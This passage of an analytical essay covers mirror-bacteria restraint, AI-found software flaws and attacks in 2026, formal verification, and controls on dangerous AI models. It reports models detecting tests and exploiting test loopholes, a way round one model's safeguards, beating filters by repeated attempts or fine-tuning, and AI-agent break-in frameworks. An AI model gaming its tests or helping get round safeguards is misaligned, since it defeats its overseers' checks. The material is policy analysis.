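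Both men have a professional interest in mirror molecules, and they disagree mainly about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that builds proteins. Zhu has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016, and says it would greatly speed up the search for drugs. Fady would prefer that nobody make one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Zhu's checkpoint seems too late for a ban on the organism itself, which scientists could adopt now while giving up almost no useful research. It is more reasonable for restrictions on molecules, which would require them to give up more.

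### Why the researchers could stop

The distance Zhu stresses also made restraint easy, because no company had a product to protect and no government had a programme near completion.

Few laboratories could try to make mirror bacteria, because it takes rare skills in both the chemistry of mirror molecules and the construction of cells. The work also depended on a small number of funders, so a few refusals removed much of the money. Some of the people best placed to do the work helped write the warning, and they could convince laboratories that the danger was real much more easily than outsiders calling for a ban.

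It also helped that mirror bacteria would be of little use. Oehm told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), an American think tank, contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when scientists warned about them and which gave their owners a strategic advantage. A state that released mirror bacteria would endanger its own population and harvests.

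### Which of these conditions will last

Mirror bacteria will not stay as far out of reach as they are now. Many groups are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch for good reasons unrelated to mirror life, and each success also brings a mirror cell closer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects further progress to cut the cost of making one and widen the range of people who might try.

Persuasion becomes less reliable as the number of capable groups grows, which is the unilateralist's curse again. If each group had a one in 1,000 chance each year of trying to make mirror bacteria (an invented figure), the chance of at least one attempt within ten years would be about 5 per cent with 5 groups, 39 per cent with 50 and over 99 per cent with 500.

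The lack of any benefit from making mirror bacteria should last longest, though it could weaken as a reason for restraint. Mirror proteins are hard to make in bulk, and some scientists proposed mirror cells as factories for that reason. If mirror drugs became a large business, a company might be tempted to build the cells. Differential technological development could help here, since better ways of making the molecules without living cells would remove the temptation. A mirror ribosome in a test tube might be the best of those ways, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror organism, which is why the argument over whether to build one is so hard to resolve.

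### Could hardening replace restraint?

Some of Buterin's defences would still work. Filters, heat and chlorine work on cells of either handedness, so clean air and treated water would protect people indoors. Doctors could stockpile the antibiotics that ought to work, and vaccines might teach the immune system to recognise the bacterium. Detection would need new instruments, because existing public health tools might miss the bacterium. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (2026) proposes one that uses the twist of the light molecules give off.

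Forests and oceans can't be protected this way. Cooper and Sweere consider controlling mirror bacteria in the open environment close to hopeless. Disinfectants would have to be applied repeatedly over enormous areas. Engineers might one day release mirror viruses to attack the bacteria, but a predator that eats only one kind of prey usually declines before eliminating it. Better protection for buildings would save many lives but do little to protect the farms people depend on for food.

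The remaining alternative is to contain the organism in a laboratory. Cooper and Sweere cite a study that found about 70 human-caused exposures to high-risk pathogens between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidents, or between one and two a year in the reported cases alone. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. That would be a good safeguard against accidents but not against someone who wanted to remove the dependence.

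If the signatories are right, mirror bacteria are a hard case for a programme that relies on defence. Wei Dai worried that one line of research without a good defence could undo success in all the others, and mirror bacteria are the most concrete candidate so far. They also support Bostrom's argument, as a plausible black ball that scientists recognised before anyone had made them. But the scientists set the work aside without a freedom tag or a world government, and perhaps a few hundred people had to be watched.

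### A lone defector

This kind of restraint does not stop anyone who ignores it. If funders refuse to support the work, a rich individual or a secret state programme could still pay for it, and nobody inspects laboratories for mirror organisms.

Lawmakers could let companies sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but forbid the sale of anything approaching a whole genome. This rule would be easier to apply than the screening of ordinary DNA orders, which has to pick out dangerous sequences among millions of harmless ones, because hardly anyone has a legitimate use for a complete mirror genome. Like ordinary screening, though, it would become much less effective once buyers could make long mirror DNA themselves.

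States are a harder problem. At a meeting of diplomats and scientists in Geneva in June 2026, someone asked how the rest of the world could hold the dozen or so countries able to do this research to account. According to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the panel pointed to the Montreal Protocol and to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where shared benefits kept countries cooperating. The Montreal Protocol is a poor guide to dealing with a defector, because an ozone treaty can still work if a few countries cheat.

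The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer but less encouraging precedent. It allows work for peaceful purposes, so it might not cover a scientist who built a mirror cell out of curiosity, and it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, joined it, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for well over a decade.

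## Software security in 2026: AI attackers and AI defenders

Programmers can rewrite software and copy a repair to a billion machines at almost no cost, whereas nobody can redesign a forest to resist mirror bacteria. If hardening works anywhere, it should work for software. In 2026 AI models overtook nearly all human experts at finding software weaknesses, and both attackers and defenders began to use them. The results so far are good for organisations that can repair their own code quickly and worrying for everybody else.

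### From a flaw to a patch

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its makers did not intend. Suppose a program copies an incoming message into a small space in memory without checking that the message fits. An attacker can send one that is too long, and the excess overwrites whatever is stored next to that space. A skilled attacker can choose the excess so that the computer treats it as instructions. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

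Repairing a flaw takes several steps, often by people who have never met:

1. Somebody finds a suspected flaw, reproduces it and judges how serious it is.
2. The finder reports it privately to the maintainers, the people responsible for the program.
3. The maintainers write, test and release a patch, which is a correction to the faulty code.
4. Everyone who uses the program installs the patch.
5. The finder publishes the details.

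The finder conventionally waits 90 days before publishing, or until about 45 days after the patch if the maintainers release one sooner. The deadline pressures maintainers who might otherwise ignore the report.

Releasing a patch also exposes anyone who is slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries, disrupting about a third of England's hospital trusts. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows for which the patch had been available free for eight weeks.

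Attackers and defenders look for software flaws in much the same way. They read the code, guess where it might go wrong and test the guess. Attackers then write an exploit and defenders write a patch, and both tasks require understanding the flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, gained its ability to attack software from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at patching. Anthropic did not train it specifically for attacks.

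Earlier tools also helped both attackers and defenders. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see which make it crash. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers, and they did. Today Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs them constantly on important open-source programs, so the maintainers have a good chance of seeing a crash first. Anthropic takes this history as a reason for hope. But Anthropic has an interest in the comparison because it sells AI models, and defenders had years to get used to fuzzers.

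### A head start for defenders

Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from the public, offering it instead to organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, with some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other companies to build comparable models soon, and it set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could search their own code first.

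About 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to check that it has reached a real bank.

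OpenAI introduced its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for vetted defenders. According to a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group has also reported significant progress on a system for finding software flaws. The commentary concludes that this ability is likely to spread, so restricting access to a single model would not contain it. Governments have since begun to influence who may use the strongest models, but a head start helps only if defenders use it to fix software flaws.

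Mozilla has used AI models to find and fix flaws in its Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025. Mythos Preview, a newer model, then helped Mozilla find 271 flaws in a later version of Firefox, and Mozilla fixed them.

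### More flaws than anyone can fix

Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have had much more trouble. By 22 May Anthropic's own scan had produced these numbers:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of every severity | 23,019 |
| Those the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that people had then checked | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and high or critical | 1,094 |
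| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model was right about nine times in ten that a flaw existed, but it overrated the severity of many, and only 62 per cent of those checked proved to be high or critical. Before reporting a flaw, somebody has to reproduce it, see whether a fix already exists and write an explanation, although Anthropic reported some flaws unchecked when maintainers asked it to. Maintainers were already struggling with large numbers of worthless AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

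The 75 patches in May came early in the 90-day period, so the low number is unsurprising. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12 per cent. The 5,087 include flaws of every severity and recent reports, and the 629 probably omit some patches that maintainers released quietly. But even if three times as many flaws had been patched, more than 3,000 would still be open.

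Companies that repair their own code do better. Anthropic's customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Security in the product's first three weeks. They could skip most of the private correspondence, and they had paid staff to do the work. Anthropic has since promised to shift its support for defenders from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

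The backlog also makes the 90-day convention harder to defend. The convention rests on the assumption that a maintainer who has not fixed a flaw in three months is negligent, which is unfair to a volunteer who receives 50 reports at once. Publishing an unfixed flaw on schedule exposes the users of the most overworked projects, but waiting longer also leaves them exposed because attackers may find the same flaw with a similar AI model.

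### Why better searching can favour attackers first

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, both then at Oxford, described a pattern that fits this situation in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). In their simple models, when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. In a model of a land invasion, a defender with enough troops can eventually cover the whole front. In a model of software security, a defender who searches hard enough eventually finds nearly all the flaws.

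Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender, searching independently, each find any given flaw with probability p. The defender patches every flaw it finds, so a flaw is usable only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is therefore 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100.

| p | Usable flaws, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
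|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 9.5 per cent |
| 0.01 | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9 per cent |
| 0.5 | 25 | practically certain |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9 per cent |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 9.5 per cent |

The program is safest when p, the share of flaws each side finds, is either very low, so the attacker finds hardly any, or very high, so the defender misses hardly any. As both sides' tools improve, the program becomes less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that. But even a defender who finds 99 of every 100 flaws will more likely than not leave the attacker one to use.

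Nobody knows p for real programs, but Firefox gives a rough clue. If most of the 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview already existed when Opus 4.6 searched, the earlier search found at most about 8 per cent of the flaws present at the time. The two searches differed in length and scope, so this is a weak estimate, but it suggests that defenders were still in the part of the table where better tools help attackers. How much Mythos Preview missed will become clearer when someone searches the same code with a better tool, but maintainers could get an estimate sooner by running two independent searches. If the second finds 90 of the 100 flaws that the first found, its p is about 0.9.

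Early access gives the two sides different values of p. With both at 0.1, the attacker has 9 usable flaws on average. If only the defender moves up to 0.9, the attacker has 1, and if only the attacker does, he has 81. The defender's head start ends once the attacker also reaches 0.9, because he then has 9 usable flaws again. Defenders therefore have to use the interval to get well beyond 0.9 or find a different way to make software safe.

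### What the calculation leaves out

The model's most serious omission is that patches protect only those who install them. Suppose both sides find 99.9 per cent of the flaws, but a hospital has installed only 90 per cent of the patches. About ten flaws remain open on its machines, and the attacker knows practically all of them, so he almost certainly has one he can use. His chance would be 67 per cent if the hospital had installed 99 per cent of the patches, and 9.5 per cent if it had installed them all.

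The model also assumes that the two sides search independently, which is too pessimistic if they use the same tools. If both sides use an AI model that always finds the same 90 of 100 flaws, the attacker finds only flaws that the defender has already patched. In practice, results vary between runs and with the money spent, so the number of usable flaws lies somewhere between zero and the nine expected from independent searches. Defenders are therefore better off if they have access to the same models as their attackers.

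An attacker often needs more than one flaw to break in. He may need one to take over a browser and another to escape the sealed-off part of the computer in which the browser runs. If he needs a flaw in each of three independent layers, and each layer has 100 flaws, his chance of breaking in at p = 0.99 is 25 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a single layer. At p = 0.999 it is less than 0.1 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent. Around p = 0.5 the extra layers make hardly any difference, because he almost certainly has a flaw in every one.

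New code also brings new flaws, so defenders never finish searching for them. Many attackers don't need a flaw, because they have a stolen password or a key that somebody left in a public file.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Before 2026 there was already some evidence of AI use in real attacks. Bengio and colleagues noted in February that AI companies had seen criminals and state-associated groups use the companies' tools. But through the summer, officials saw record numbers of patches and no matching rise in attacks. That was still their view on 3 November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual report.

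Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using software frameworks in which AI agents carry out a break-in step by step. Security testers had built these frameworks to probe their clients' defences. Attackers ran them with illegally resold access to commercial models, or with capable open-weight models, which anyone can run and nobody can recall because their developers have published the parameters. The most common framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

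In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI could transform both attack and defence within months. In its annual report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it highly likely that by 2028 somebody will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure, locking up files and demanding payment.

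Attackers' tools are also still improving. In May, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test hacking ability. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models then solved the hardest network AISI has built, although its designers had planted no flaw in it. The NCSC responded on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which advises organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours.

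### Would ordinary precautions have been enough?

The NCSC believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. None of the weaknesses was new, and the AI agents had no tools that an ordinary attacker lacked. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than ordinary attackers, and they cost little to run. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The precautions are familiar, such as installing patches promptly, requiring a second proof of identity besides a password, and keeping logs that reveal an intruder.

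This is good evidence that hardening can work against today's attackers, but weaker evidence about the best ones, because an agency mostly sees attacks that somebody has noticed, and an attacker with a secret flaw would try to stay undetected. The autumn attacks also do not test Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument very well, because it concerns an attacker who wins by knowing something the defender does not, and these attackers mostly exploited weaknesses that defenders knew about and had not fixed.

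Defenders often have good reasons to leave systems unchanged. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC. Attackers can let an AI try things freely, because an exploit either works or fails and a failure does them little harm. Defenders have no such clear signal of success, and they act on live systems. A patch can take down the network it was meant to protect, so somebody has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

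In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Chismon adds that some company directors would see little difference between an attack that brings down their systems and a botched fix that does the same.

If one patch in 1,000 breaks something important, an organisation that installs 100 patches a year has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one serious failure, and one that installs 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. Testing each patch for longer lowers the risk but leaves the flaw open for longer. In May the NCSC told organisations to get ready for a surge in patches, in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026). In October the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, patched more than 1,000 flaws in a single month.

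AI can take over some of the defenders' work without this risk. AISI and the NCSC list three uses in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*: hardening systems in advance, detecting and investigating threats, and responding automatically. Only automatic response requires acting on a live system during an attack. Chismon suggests beginning with low-risk work, such as summarising intelligence for human analysts, and judging anything more ambitious partly by whether people could undo it. He considers making automatic responses safe an unsolved problem.

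The NCSC's annual report nevertheless concludes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems, can change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour on them. Chismon is pessimistic about the short term, so the two views are compatible. But defenders have to work for this advantage, so it offers little assurance to organisations that have put off the work for years.

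### Proofs in place of patches

Formal verification offers defenders an alternative to racing attackers to find flaws. A programmer first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. Somebody then constructs a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification for every permitted input, and a separate program checks each step. The proof shows that the code has no flaws of a certain kind, so an attacker's skill at finding them no longer matters.

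Formal verification suits AI because the proof checker rejects bad proofs, however many the AI produces. This provides the clear signal of success that Chismon finds missing elsewhere in defence. Until recently, the obstacle was labour. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found flaws that had gone undetected for years. The researchers started from tests that people had already written for fuzzers, which can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. At a billion inputs a second, trying every 16-byte input would take about ten billion trillion years. Claude's proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes.

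EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the proofs. They cover 239 starting points within the libraries and establish that the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They assume a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of chip found in few phones or servers. Code compiled for other chips is different, so the guarantee does not strictly carry over, though a mistake in the source code would usually appear in both versions. A program can also finish normally and still do the wrong thing. The flaw in wolfSSL mattered because the library could accept a forged certificate, and a proof that it never crashes would not rule that out.

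Another case shows the strengths and limits of proofs. According to the programmer's blog kirancodes.me, ten AI agents wrote a version of the widely used compression library zlib and proved it correct in the proof language Lean. A tester then attacked it with Claude's help. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program itself but revealed two bugs in places the proofs did not cover, one of them in the supporting software on which Lean programs run. An attacker would look in those places, but would have far fewer of them to search.

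Verification is still a long way from covering most software. In April, Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommended starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and only where there was a concrete plan for people to adopt the verified version. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines. For large programs, and for organisations in a hurry, the article favours other measures as well. Like a patch, a verified program protects only the people who run it.

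### Who pays for secure software

The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote in 2025 that the industry knows how to build secure products but that the commercial incentives to do so are too weak. Richard Horne, who heads the agency, calls the result "doing tech on the cheap". *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that even state-sponsored hackers often exploit flaws for which a patch is available. The British government now plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause. Buterin proposes similar liability for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. Liability would be hard to apply to volunteers who earn nothing from the open-source code they write, so it would have to fall on the companies that build products with that code.

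Britain is also paying for some of the defence directly. It has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that detect and block attacks, and £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The total is about £2 per person. The NCSC will provide the platform and the intelligence for Cyber Shield, while security companies and open-source developers build agents that run inside each organisation. This mixes the two approaches, since the state coordinates the defence but does not operate it alone. It shares a risk with Bostrom's Panopticon, because anyone who corrupted the common platform could reach every organisation connected to it.

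In an earlier forecast, the NCSC expected a divide by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that become more vulnerable. The danger depends on which systems fall behind. A ransomware gang needs only one victim that can pay, but someone trying to cause a catastrophe would have to disable power, water or food supplies in many places at once. The operators of those systems have the strongest reason to harden them first, but they also have some of the oldest equipment and the most difficulty shutting it down to install patches.

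## Dangerous AI models: restricting access or preparing society

Software defenders got a head start in April 2026 because Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public. Some people want governments to similarly restrict access to every dangerous AI model and to guard the models much as inspectors guard enriched uranium. Others expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever governments do, and would rather use the time before that happens to make society harder to hurt.

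### Is there anything like uranium to guard?

The obvious thing to guard is a model's weights, which are only numbers. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit internet connection in a little over two hours. Unlike stealing uranium, copying weights leaves the originals in place, so there is no missing stock for inspectors to measure.

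Chips are a closer match to uranium. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the best ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. This supply chain is a narrower chokepoint than uranium mining. But highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, while companies buy millions of AI chips a year for search engines, drug research and customer service. Inspectors who find a hidden enrichment plant therefore have good reason to suspect a weapon, but a large data centre is much weaker evidence that someone is building a dangerous model.

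The chokepoint also weakens with time. A bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material, as it did in 1945, but the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that more efficient methods were cutting this requirement about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years, and inspectors would have to track ever smaller facilities.

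### Where prevention can act

Governments and companies can intervene at several points between the chip factory and the user.

**Limits on chips** slow the training of new models. The United States has required licences for sending advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

**Release rules** decide when a model may reach the public. SB-1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety tests for models costing over $100 million to train. In *d/acc*, Buterin says he thinks the bill was too closely tied to the technology of the day, because the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a competitive model for about $6 million. Most companies' safety commitments are voluntary, though Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. They also find that testing has become less reliable, because models more often detect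 that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

**Customer checks** require the seller to find out who is buying. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the conditions of some American licences to export chips to China. The buyer must screen its customers and keep prohibited users from connecting remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, the weights of models trained on the chips may not go to undisclosed users without American permission. Read literally, that would stop a customer from publishing such a model.

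**Withholding the weights** lets a company keep its other controls. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can refuse requests, watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw the model. It can do none of these with an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also bypass the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means giving the model a little extra training.

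If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts to get dangerous help, somebody who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A company that hosts the model can notice the repeated attempts and close the account, but nobody sees the attempts when the model runs on a private computer.

### The American tests of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the National Security Agency and other bodies were to write a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. Developers may decline. The report warns that this leaves gaps, and that collecting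 sensitive details of models on federal computers would attract spies.

Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much harder line, ordering Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

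According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed that somebody had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The method consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same and that defenders use this ability every day. The company had an interest in saying so, but a filter that blocks requests to find flaws does also block people trying to repair them.

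The models returned after about two and a half weeks. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that a new filter blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model. Fable 5 returned worldwide, Bove (2026) reported on 1 July in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, while Mythos 5 returned only for selected American organisations. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

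As prevention, the order was much faster than anything in the nuclear field, since one letter cut off access to two models worldwide in an evening. It worked because Anthropic held the weights and was subject to American law. If the company had published the weights, nobody could have cut off access. The order was also very blunt, and a more precise one would require identity checks on ordinary users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* already advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality.

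Two think tanks with very different politics describe the voluntary scheme as a de facto licensing regime, the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center's paper accepts that another administration might have restricted the same models. It objects mainly to the secrecy, because a president could let his own party use a powerful model before an election and delay it for the opposition. Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered.

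This is a small example of the danger Buterin sees in the centre. Part of the problem looks fixable. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests secret but publishing a threshold of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether the rules apply to them. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

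Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. One uncertainty is whether model weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes building free speech protections into any licensing scheme without first resolving that question.

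In November the government turned back to chips. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted American chips by renting time in data centres abroad. Quartz (2026) also reported suspicions that they had bought the chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule, which took effect on 19 November. Chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need one, unless the buyer is American-owned.

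The rule accounts for remote access to computing power, so it fits the technology better than a customs check on physical shipments. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau responsible, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing limits through third countries. The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it cannot recall those that Chinese companies have already published.

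### How far behind are open-weight models?

Any restriction on a particular ability lasts only until somebody publishes a model that has it. Epoch AI has estimated the delay in several ways:

| Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models against the best closed ones on individual benchmarks, up to late 2024 | 5 to 22 months |
| The best open-weight models against the best of any kind on a combined index, in 2025 | About 3 months on average |
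| The best Chinese models against the best American ones, 2023 to 2025 | About 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Models that run on one consumer graphics card against the best of any kind, in 2025 | Less than a year |

The estimates differ because they compare different things, and none measures dangerous skills directly. The opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, puts the performance gap at about 15 per cent, which does not translate into months. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and are still some months behind.

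Benchmarks may overstate how capable the followers' models are, since developers can train models to do well on well-known tests. But a follower can catch up quickly by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. American officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models.

The lag also depends on when a company discovers a model's dangerous ability. Finding it before release gives the world more warning than finding it after launch. Withholding the model therefore helps even if it does not slow the followers, provided that the company tells somebody what it has found.

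### Buterin's pause button

The hardware pause that Buterin would accept if liability proved too weak is a way to shut down most of the world's AI computing for a limited period. The version he favours in *d/acc* works as follows:

1. Manufacturers put a secure module into every industrial-scale AI chip they make, but not into chips for laptops or other consumer devices.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, each add a digital signature to a message that permits the chips to keep running.
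3. The module checks the signatures. If any of the three is missing, the chip stops.
4. The same message works for every chip, so the signatories cannot authorise one machine without authorising all of them.

The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

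Buterin criticises central control but accepts this scheme, in which the signatories would have far less power than the officers of Bostrom's Panopticon. They would not learn what anybody was computing. They could not favour a friend or punish an enemy, because they could only stop everybody, including their own governments. Buterin regards armed forces as the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects ordinary regulation to exempt them. An all-or-nothing signal makes such exemptions much harder. He prefers such a signal to export controls, which are based on the assumption that one side can be trusted and the other cannot.

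The button would place little burden on developers until somebody used it. Buterin also expects people to resist extending the scheme to their own computers, because connecting to the internet every week would be a nuisance.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose something similar on a longer timescale. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks AI's present course is likely to end in catastrophe. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work on demand. They expect it to be used for a halt that could last decades, whereas Buterin wants to gain a year or two for building defences.

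### What could defeat it

Old chips without the module would be the first obstacle. If the world's stock of AI computing doubled every year, every new chip carried the module and owners kept all their old chips, those with the module would make up 90 per cent of the total after 3.3 years and 99 per cent after 6.6 years. A government that began during a crisis would therefore be able to switch off almost none of the existing stock.

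Some owners would try to disable the module, and a state with its own chip factories could make chips without it. Buterin suggests random inspections, which would need the kind of access that Iran has refused nuclear inspectors. Data centres are at least hard to hide, because they are large and use a lot of electricity.

Requiring all three signatures means the system can be stopped quickly, but also makes it easy to stop by mistake. If each body had a one in 1,000 chance of failing to sign in any given week, because of a cyberattack or legal dispute, for instance, the chance of an accidental shutdown each year would be 14 per cent. Any one body could also threaten to shut down the world's data centres unless its demands were met. Requiring only two of the three signatures would prevent this, but it would also prevent any single body from stopping a dangerous project.

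The effect of the pause would also fade. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given model threefold a year, they would make up for a 90 per cent reduction in available computing in about two years, and a 99 per cent reduction in about four. Progress would slow during a pause, however, because researchers need chips for experiments. Buterin calls the button a temporary stopgap, and expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today.

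The pause's most serious weakness is that it could help criminals who misuse AI more than the people defending against them. Criminals could keep running open-weight models on their own computers, because the scheme deliberately leaves consumer machines alone, while hospitals and security companies that rent AI from data centres would lose most of their access. The pause makes more sense against projects that need enormous computing power, such as training a far more capable system or running millions of copies of one.

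### The case for preparing society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the best-known case for resilience in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They oppose treating models like nuclear material because the knowledge needed to build them is already widespread and training is getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become ever more intrusive. They also argue that a society that relies on keeping models in a few hands becomes fragile, because nobody has prepared for one getting out.

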